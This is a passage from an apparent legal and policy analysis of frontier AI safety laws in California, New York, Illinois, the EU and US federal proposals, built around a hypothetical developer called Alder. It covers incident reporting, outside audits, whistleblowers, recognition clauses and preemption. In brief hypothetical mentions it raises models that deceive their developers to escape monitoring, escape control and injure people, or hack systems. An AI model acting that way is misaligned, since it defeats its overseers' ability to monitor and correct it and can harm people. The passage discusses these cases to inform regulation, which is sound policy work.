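
But the definitions would still differ. California's form must include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Alder could not honestly give any for the stolen weights, because nobody was hurt. It could send a voluntary warning, but it should not label the theft a critical safety incident.

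The earliest reports are also the most likely to be wrong. In the laboratory case, the account Alder gave after three days relied on a log that its engineers later found misleading. If Alder had also sent that account to California the same day, it would have gained nothing and had a third report to correct. The EU's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure leaves even less time to check the facts.

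A mistake in an early report can spread, because authorities may pass reports on to other authorities. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's office send an incident report to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending the report to the attorney general. In deciding, the office "may consider" trade secrets and security, while California and Illinois must "strongly consider" such risks before sharing a report. In Illinois, the developer sends the report directly to the attorney general, who can seek penalties.

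New York expressly keeps a report exempt from its public records law after another government body receives it. That protection may not apply outside the state. If California or Illinois sent a copy to a federal agency, its confidentiality there would depend on the exemptions in federal law. State and federal authorities can also investigate a company at the same time. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California announced its subpoena a day after news that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers would likely escalate.

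Alder should therefore assume that officials will compare its reports. None of the three states' incident provisions includes a statement that a report is not an admission of fault, but New York lets a large developer argue later that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Alder should keep one record of the facts, including when it learned each of them, and a separate note on how each law classifies the event. Every report should draw on that record, so that reports differ only where the laws do. If the deadline is close and Alder can't tell whether a definition applies, it should file and explain the doubt. If the definition plainly doesn't apply, Alder should record why it didn't file, because members of the public can also report incidents and an agency may ask why the company did not.

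### California's reporting system and its first summary

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened a secure online portal for critical safety incident reports and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the state cybersecurity centre's site, says that developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through the portal. The page does not give the number of reports received or mention an annual summary.

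Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, but it can choose which public reports to review. How it will sort them is one of the design choices still open in California's system, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. *Trust but Verify* also argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES.

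SB 53 requires the office to send the legislature and the governor an annual report "beginning January 1, 2027", so the first is not yet due. The report will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The statute allows the office and the attorney general to share individual reports with the legislature and the governor but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that the state will share them, possibly with trade secrets redacted. For anyone else, the annual summary may be the main official source on how often developers report incidents.

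The first summary may not contain much. So few companies train frontier models that even a total could reveal who reported an incident, which gives the office a reason to leave out details. A low total would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents happened, that developers failed to report them, or that events like the Hugging Face hack fell outside the definition. The office could make the figures more useful by listing separately how many reports came from developers, how many came from the public, and how many it judged not to meet the definition.

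In their own annual reports, the New York and Illinois agencies could use their incident data to recommend a broader definition.

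## Arranging outside audits and internal oversight

Most of what regulators know about Alder comes from the company itself, which writes its own framework, summarises its own tests and decides whether an event is a reportable incident. Only Illinois will legally require Alder to hire an outsider to check this work every year. California and New York require Alder to disclose how much third parties took part in its assessments, but it can comply by saying that none did. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside testing of models, with exceptions, and the White House accord includes a voluntary promise to hire an auditor.

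### Audits, evaluations and certificates

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a company did what it promised. If Alder's framework requires two people to approve any export of model weights, the auditor compares the approval records with the access logs. In an evaluation, an outsider tests the model, for example by measuring how well it finds and exploits software flaws. In a certification, an outside body checks a company's processes against a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

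Alder could keep every promise in a weak framework and pass an audit while selling a dangerous model. An evaluation of the model might reveal the danger, but it would not show whether staff were ignoring the two-person rule.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with earlier ones that rely on "self-reported compliance measures". The Illinois law does give the checking to an outside auditor, but the auditor will measure Alder largely against a framework that Alder wrote, so the audit can be only as demanding as that framework. If a developer uses the same framework in both states, New York's requirement that it be detailed could make the Illinois audit more useful by giving the auditor more specific promises to check.

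### The Illinois audit

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would still examine how Alder responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that, but the act does not require the auditor to check whether each report reached the state on time.

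Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earned large consulting fees from Alder could also audit it. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

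The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI safety audits have no equally established standard, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer in quite different ways. The act at least requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

Alder must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to recheck a finding later.

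The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and say how to improve. It also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their responsibilities. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Even if those officials request the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Alder must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

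The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If Alder can wait until December 2028 to retain its first auditor and the work takes six months, the public might not see a report until July 2029. A company that fails to have an audit performed faces the act's main civil penalty. It faces no penalty for receiving a critical report, but the attorney general could use the report to find where the company broke its framework, which does carry a penalty.

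### Why only Illinois kept the requirement

CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE bill included an audit requirement, which met "fierce opposition" and is not in the signed text. California's SB 53 briefly had a similar requirement, and CSIS takes its removal as a sign that there was no clear agreement on the idea. SB 53 no longer required audits by the time Governor Hochul rewrote New York's bill to follow California's.

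Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said its purpose was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*). Her statement explains why she wanted a strong law, but not why the audit requirement survived in Illinois when similar proposals had failed elsewhere.

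Timing probably helped. By mid-2026 the largest developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so Illinois was adding a check on existing documents. Its legislators also gave companies until 2028 to prepare. They acted after Mythos's release had made even the Trump administration more concerned about frontier models.

Illinois may remain an exception in making outside audits compulsory. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require them, but CSIS says the bill is not close to approval and could lose the requirement, as California's SB 53 did. Massachusetts's S. 2630, like California's law, would require only disclosure. Some bills in Congress would assign the audits to independent verification organisations.

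### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, and CSIS describes the idea as controversial in Europe too. However, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

There are two exceptions. The company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks it has already found acceptable. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

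The first exception could cover a minor update to Alder's existing model, but probably not a new model with much stronger hacking skills. The second is easier to abuse, since a company that offers poor terms may attract few evaluators. But a company that uses no outside evaluators has to justify this in its Model Report, and the AI Office can question the explanation. The office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

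### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company agreed to:

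- set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"; and
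- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive reports from the internal and external teams.

The first commitment names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration announced no way to enforce it. The text leaves room for legislation over time: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

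The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The White House published the dates that evening in a statement on X, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, summarises:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
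| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

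The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The dates create a practical problem because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor's job is also unclear. The December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which suggests continuing supervision, while the accord describes an assessment of whether the controls work. A company should define the job in the auditor's contract.

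The accord can still have legal consequences. If Alder had signed it and copied its promises into its safety framework, California could enforce them. A company that falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls could also violate the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### One engagement for three sets of rules

Suppose that Alder has joined the accord and follows the EU Code. It would like one outside engagement to cover both, as well as the Illinois audit. The requirements differ as follows:

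| | Illinois audit | White House accord | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | The model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side; payment cannot depend on the result | "Independent", without a stated test | Independent and suitably qualified |
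| Access | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | No stated terms | The model, including versions with few safeguards |
| Timing | Every year from 2028 | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing | Before a new model goes on the market |
| Who receives the results | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the board | The AI Office, in the Model Report |

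The Illinois audit and the accord overlap the most. An auditor who checks that the two-person rule worked throughout the year can use the same logs to report on both Alder's compliance and its controls. The detailed assessment of internal controls that Illinois requires would also cover much of the internal team's work under the accord.

The EU evaluation needs different people and a different schedule from the audit. If Alder plans to release a model in March, it cannot wait for an audit that ends in December. Alder should arrange an evaluation for each major release and give the results to the auditor as evidence. The auditor can then check, without repeating the tests, that they took place as Alder promised in its framework.

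If one firm designed Alder's tests and later audited whether Alder had tested its models properly, it would be judging its own work. Illinois does not expressly forbid this, but ordinary auditing standards treat it as a threat to independence. Using two firms with a shared plan would be safer but cost more. Alder should apply the Illinois rule on financial interests to both firms because it is the most specific of the three.

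The contract also has to give each firm the access it needs. Illinois's list of materials covers documents but does not expressly include the model. An evaluator who can use only the public version might report that the model refuses dangerous requests but miss what it could do with its safeguards removed.

Alder should commission separate reports for Illinois and its board, both based on the same evidence. Illinois does not let a company redact its audit report merely to avoid embarrassment, so blunt advice meant for the board could become public if Alder had a single report. The two reports must still agree on the facts, and the Illinois report must include any material deviation, even if the board has already read about it. Because Alder uses the same core framework in all three states, California and New York could also use a deviation published in Illinois as evidence.

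The auditor whom Alder hires in December 2026 could run a trial audit against the California framework in 2027 and report to the board. Alder would then have time to fix its record-keeping before the first audit that it must publish. It should sign a new engagement for Illinois in 2028, when the act begins requiring it to retain an auditor annually. The trial carries a legal risk, because if it finds that Alder has broken a commitment in the California framework, the board will know that Alder is already in breach.

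### Employees as a second check

An auditor may visit once a year and see only what the company provides. Employees see what happens between visits, and may know which documents are missing. Their legal protection varies widely:

| | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 |
| California | "Covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law |
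| Illinois | Covered employees, defined almost identically | Such a danger, or a violation of the act |
| New York | Employees and contractors, under the state's general law | Violations of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU | Workers, contractors and some people connected to them, such as relatives | Breaches of the AI Act |
| White House accord | Nobody | None of the four commitments covers employees' reports |

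RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law reduces the effect of that omission. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law covers contractors and serious harm to even one person. In California, a covered employee who warns of a danger to 49 people may have no protection unless the company has also broken a law. The EU's protection depends on each member state's law, so an engineer Alder employs in San Francisco may be unable to use it.

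California and Illinois require large developers to let covered employees raise concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report concerned. Alder could route these reports to the same board committee that hears from the auditor. The committee would then notice if employees described a problem the auditor had missed.

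The remedies are uneven. A California employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the law can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But LawAI notes that the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. In Illinois, SB 315's main civil penalty does not cover retaliation, and the bill creates no right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

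Illinois's law also seems to contain a drafting error. KPMG lists covered employees' reports among the records that SB 315 exempts from public disclosure, but the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 does not mention employees. A court might well correct the reference, and other exemptions could apply, but an employee should get legal advice before assuming a report will stay confidential.

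The gap is more serious for outside evaluators. LawAI found that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation, although developers often use contractors to test their models. An evaluator who told California that Alder had hidden a dangerous result could lose the contract. The Illinois act lets a developer require its auditor to keep information confidential and does not expressly allow the auditor to warn the state before the report is finished. Alder can close both gaps by promising in its contracts not to penalise auditors or evaluators who report a serious danger to the authorities.

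## When one government accepts compliance with another's rules

Alder could avoid some of this repeated work if one government accepted compliance with another's rules, but the three state laws allow this only for federal rules. California's clause came first, and New York copied most of it.

### How California's clause works

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It lets the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Whichever it designates must have standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

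A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal document. California then treats the developer as complying with the incident-reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time, and Cal OES must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

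Suppose Cal OES has designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and Alder has declared that it will follow that rule. One of Alder's models then causes a reportable injury. If Alder reports the injury to the federal agency after 60 hours, it doesn't have to report separately to California. If it reports after five days, it has broken California law, even though California's own rule would have allowed 15 days.

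A declaration can therefore leave a developer worse off. Alder would have to obey a binding federal rule whether or not it made a declaration. Declaring would only spare it a short state form, and would add a state penalty for any mistake in complying with the federal rule. Some developers may reasonably prefer to file separately with each government.

The clause could be more useful for voluntary guidance. CAISI, for example, might publish advice on incident reporting that explained what "loss of control" means, which the state laws don't. If Cal OES designated that advice, a developer could choose to comply with it because its definitions are clearer. California could then penalise that developer for not following the advice, even though it would remain voluntary under federal law.

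### The limits of the clause

The clause covers only incident reporting. California would still require Alder to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to send summaries of risks from internal use, because those duties are in the preceding section of the code. The 24-hour duty to warn an authority of imminent danger is in the same section as the clause, so a federal document should match that duty as well as the 15-day deadline.

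Cal OES cannot designate the EU's Code of Practice or another state's law. Even if the statute allowed it to designate the EU Code, a developer that reported only to the EU would leave out some incidents that California's law covers. California counts any bodily injury that results from losing control of a frontier model, while the EU requires serious harm to a person's health. California can also require a report when a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt, which none of the EU's categories clearly covers.

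Cal OES "may" designate a document but is not required to. The statute does not define "substantially equivalent" or give developers a right to demand a designation. Because the office must act by regulation, it would normally have to publish a proposal and accept public comments for at least 45 days.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal document so far. Its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists none and provides no way to declare an intention to follow one. Cal OES also has little to choose from while no federal statute governs frontier AI.

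### The clauses in New York and Illinois

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to designate | Agency may, by regulation | Agency may, by regulation | Agency must, on its website |
| What the federal document must cover | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits |
| What a developer satisfies by following it | The incident-reporting section | The incident-reporting duty | The act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standards |
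| Copies of federal reports for the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the conditions lapse | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

New York's clause is in the RAISE Act itself, so the Department of Financial Services needs to issue a regulation only to name a federal document. Cooley calls the clause a "federal reciprocity provision" and says it mirrors California's. But New York added a requirement that developers send the state copies of any federal incident reports "concurrently", according to a close paraphrase of the act by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a developer violates the RAISE Act if it fails to meet the designated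 standards.

Illinois sets stricter conditions for accepting a federal document but makes a stronger commitment to accept one. The document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and it must require independent audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster points out is absent in California and New York. The agency "shall" designate at least one document, but it cannot do so until a suitable one exists.

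To meet the audit condition, federal audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of critical safety incidents, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Illinois's own audit requirement does not expressly cover incident reporting, so a federal law that copied it word for word could fail to qualify.

A developer that follows a designated document complies with "this Act", which could mean the whole Illinois law. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, to mean that following the document satisfies only the Illinois requirements that correspond to it. Under the broader reading, Alder might not need to file its Illinois disclosure statement even if the federal document required nothing similar. The narrower reading fits the phrase "to the extent that" better and is safer for planning.

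The Illinois act also lacks California's rule that a developer's protection ends when Cal OES revokes the designation. It mentions only the developer's own withdrawal. If Congress weakened a designated law, a developer could argue that it was still complying with the Illinois act by following the weaker version. A court might well reject that argument, but the Illinois legislature could remove the doubt by copying a few words from California's law.

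### Testing three candidates

Of the federal documents, developers are most likely to ask about the White House accord, since six of them signed it. The other two candidates here are hypothetical. One is a federal regulation that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as the state laws define them, within 72 hours. The other has the same deadline but covers only incidents that kill someone or cause catastrophic damage.

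| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Federal rule with the states' definition | Qualifies if it includes a 24-hour rule for imminent danger | Qualifies if it also starts the clock at a reasonable belief | Fails without independent audits |
| Federal rule with a narrower definition | Should fail | Should fail | Fails |

The accord doesn't qualify because none of its commitments requires a company to report incidents to a government, so Cal OES would have no reporting standard to compare with its own. It's also doubtful that a set of promises by companies counts as a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document", even with the president's signature. The accord would probably meet the purpose condition, because it names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. If the White House later published guidance asking the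 signatories to report incidents by a fixed deadline, that guidance might qualify in California and New York.

The federal rule with the states' definition is stricter than California's ordinary rule, since its deadline is 72 hours rather than 15 days. But if it had no separate deadline for emergencies, a developer that learned on Monday morning that its model might soon kill someone could wait until Thursday to report it, while California requires a warning by Tuesday. Cal OES should insist on an equivalent emergency rule before designating the federal rule.

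New York's deadline is also 72 hours, but the two periods could start at different times. If the federal period started only when a developer confirmed an incident, a company could investigate for two weeks before confirming it and still report on time. In New York, the period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Department of Financial Services should therefore compare the starting points as well as the number of hours.

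The narrower rule is the hardest case of the three, because it sets a much faster deadline than California's law but has a shorter list of incidents. A developer could argue that Cal OES should judge the rule as a whole, and that the faster deadline makes up for the shorter list. The words "substantially equivalent" leave some room for that argument.

This argument is weak because a short deadline doesn't help if nobody has to report the incident. Under the narrower rule, Alder would not have to tell any US authority about a model that deceived its engineers to escape monitoring, or one that escaped control and broke someone's arm. Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that can warn the state before anyone is hurt. California's own definition is already too narrow to cover the Hugging Face hack, as Pho reported, so the state has little room to accept a narrower one.

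If Cal OES designated the narrower federal rule anyway, Alder would comply with the state's reporting section by following that rule, which would not require it to report the deception. California could not easily penalise Alder for staying silent, because it would have to revoke the designation first.

### OpenAI's proposal and a similar Illinois bill

OpenAI asked for a much broader form of recognition while California was still debating SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025. Lehane asked California to treat developers as meeting its requirements if they signed the EU Code of Practice or a similar framework, or if they made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (since renamed CAISSI).

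OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the EU Code, and it had also committed to working with CAISI on evaluations, so it was well placed to use both routes. Lehane separately asked the state to exempt smaller developers. The company made a similar point about compliance costs in a public letter quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

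The legislature did not adopt the proposal. It would have covered all the state's requirements for frontier developers, while California's final clause covers only incident reports. The proposal also tied compliance to signing a framework or an agreement, but the final clause depends on whether the developer meets the federal standards. Under the letter's wording, a company that signed the EU Code and then ignored it could still have claimed to comply with California law.

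Recognising a federal testing agreement would also have replaced one kind of oversight with another. CAISI's testers might find a dangerous capability that a state official would miss. But the public would not learn from their work what safety promises a company had made, and Cal OES would not learn that a model had injured someone. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever regulator suits it best. The term describes the risk fairly, though a company that fully followed the EU Code would do more than SB 53 requires on most subjects.

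A separate Illinois bill, not the law Governor Pritzker signed, used a similar design with more safeguards. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would first need its own safety protocol, substantially similar to the one the bill described. It could then agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or make an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models and let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models. The developer would have to certify any such federal agreement to the state's attorney general.

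The bill offered developers protection from liability, a much larger benefit than having one fewer form to file. A developer that met its conditions would not be liable for critical harms, such as the death of 100 people, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A mistake about whether two regimes were equivalent could leave victims without compensation, so a state should want much stronger evidence of equivalence before it uses recognition to limit liability.

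The same bill would have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. None of the three enacted laws does this, although most of the exact duplication is between states. Alder's incident reports to California, New York and Illinois would contain nearly the same facts under nearly the same definition. The enacted clauses instead offer relief from duplicate federal requirements, which do not yet exist.

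### Sharing reports instead of waiving them

US cybersecurity law lets a company report an incident once while ensuring that two federal agencies get the information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to require critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. A company can skip that report if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. The exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports.

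CIRCIA requires the two agencies to decide whether their rules are similar before a company relies on the exception. It also requires federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports to pass them to CISA within 24 hours. California's clause requires neither an agreement with the federal agency nor a copy of the report. CIRCIA could not solve Alder's problem directly, because its exception covers reports to federal agencies, not to states.

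The European Commission proposed a different solution in November 2025. Companies would send incident reports to a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would route them to the authorities responsible under each law. The proposal originally covered laws on network security, data protection and financial services, among others, but not the AI Act. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

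A single entry point saves less work than recognition, because the company must still check each law's definition and deadline. It also carries less risk, because no authority has to accept a weaker rule or give up a report. The three states could build a similar entry point. Their forms must collect the same information. Each statute requires its agency to set up a reporting mechanism, and none forbids the agencies from sharing one.

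### What a state gains and gives up

Recognition would let Alder's staff work from one definition and one deadline while they were still trying to contain an incident. It would also reduce the chance that reports written on different days contradicted each other. Lehane's argument was about expertise. He wrote that national frameworks can support safety reviews and testing that "a state simply cannot do", including work that needs sensitive information. That is persuasive for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon, but much less so for incident reports, because state officials don't need a security clearance to read a report that a model injured three people.

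California's clause also lets the state keep its power to enforce. If a federal agency took no action over a late report from Alder, California's attorney general still could, because breaking the designated federal rule violates state law. This matters when the federal administration opposes strict regulation. But the attorney general would have to know the report was late, and the clause doesn't give California the right to see it.

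Losing those reports would undermine one of the law's main purposes. In the findings reproduced by AGORA, the legislature calls timely reporting to the government "essential" for authorities to respond to emerging risks. Ziosi describes SB 53 more broadly as a way to produce evidence for future policy. If developers began reporting to the federal government instead, the total in Cal OES's annual summary could fall even if the number of incidents rose.

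New York's requirement to send copies avoids most of this loss with almost no extra work for the developer, which has already written the report. Cal OES might be able to get the same result by designating only federal documents that provide for sharing reports with states. The statute provides that a document "does not need to" require reports to California, but it does not bar the office from preferring one that does.

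California may soon need the reports more. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let it order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if the legislature adopted them, Cal OES could not rely on a federal agency to pass on news of an emergency whenever that agency chose to.

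A broader state definition would also raise the standard for recognition. Suppose Cal OES had designated a federal rule that matched today's definition, and California then required developers to report hacks that injured nobody. The federal rule would no longer be equivalent, and Cal OES would have to revoke the designation even though the federal rule had not changed. The clause has no transition period, so Alder should keep its California reporting procedure ready even after declaring that it will follow a federal rule.

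## Judging whether a federal statute would displace state duties

California decides whether to recognise a federal rule but has no control over preemption. Proposals in Congress since 2025 range from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to bills that would leave every stronger state rule in force, so compliance teams need to be able to interpret a preemption clause themselves.

### How federal law overrides state law

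Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause stating what states may not do. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, overrides state laws relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock's LawAI essay *AI Federalism* (2025) points out that the Act did not override state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or pilot licensing.

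Under field preemption, federal law can displace state law even without a preemption clause, if federal rules on a subject are so extensive that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act this way for the construction and operation of nuclear power plants, although many other state laws on those plants survived. Field preemption currently poses little threat to the state AI laws because there are hardly any binding federal rules on frontier AI.

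Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose a federal statute required Alder to keep an incident secret during an investigation while New York required a report. Alder could not do both, so New York's duty would not apply. Obstruction is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal regulation giving carmakers a choice of safety devices blocked a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though the federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability. A federal statute can therefore displace some state duties without a preemption clause, and even with a clause that protects state law.

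### Floors, ceilings and freezes

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay its higher minimum wage. A ceiling makes the federal rule both the minimum and the maximum. States cannot set requirements for medical devices that are "different from" the federal ones, and Bullock considers that broad ban proportionate to the intricacy of the federal device rules. A freeze temporarily stops states from passing or enforcing certain laws, whether or not a federal rule applies in the meantime.

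The phrase "national standard" could mean either a floor or a ceiling. Alder could drop its New York procedure if the standard were a ceiling, but would need both that procedure and a federal one if it were a floor.

### What to look for in a preemption clause

Few preemption clauses name the state laws they override, so their scope depends on the verb. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) contrasts "relating to", which covers any state law with a connection to the subject, with "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws that name the subject in their text. The federal law on commercial email uses the second phrase. Scope also depends on the noun, since a clause about "AI models" can override more state laws than one about "frontier models".

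Most of the AI proposals have a savings clause that exempts "generally applicable" laws from preemption. These laws, such as those against fraud, treat AI companies like anyone else. Some proposals also exempt laws on particular subjects, such as child safety.

A federal statute's effective dates can matter as much as its scope. A statute normally takes effect when the president signs it, unless it sets another date. If the preemption clause takes effect at once and the federal duties start a year later, neither the state nor the federal duties apply during that year.

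A developer should then look for a federal replacement for each state duty separately. A bill might replace incident reports but not whistleblower protections, or replace a duty for the largest companies and leave smaller ones with none.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for generally applicable laws. In later negotiations, its supporters cut the period to five years and tied it to federal broadband funding. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

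The moratorium imposed no federal duties on AI developers. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and no US frontier AI law would have required a developer to report a model that escaped its control. Supporters said a federal framework would come later. Bullock replied that Congress would have had less reason to write one once the state laws were gone, and that nobody would have learned from experience which state rules worked.

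Congressional Republicans tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that November, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a discussion draft that combined federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft's federal duties closely followed those in the state laws.

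The draft used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue would have lost its state duties and gained no federal ones. Covered developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, the same time limit as in California. The draft's definition of an incident did not require anyone to suffer harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer.

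Its audit requirement went further than Illinois's. A large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation" within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, to check its compliance and also judge whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate. CAISI's funding would have risen to $100 million a year, ten times its allocation.

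The preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" and exempted "post-deployment activities". The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the three frontier laws most. Bullock would have called it a "very reasonable compromise" if it had overridden only those three, because he thought the federal duties were better. But he thought courts would read the clause more broadly.

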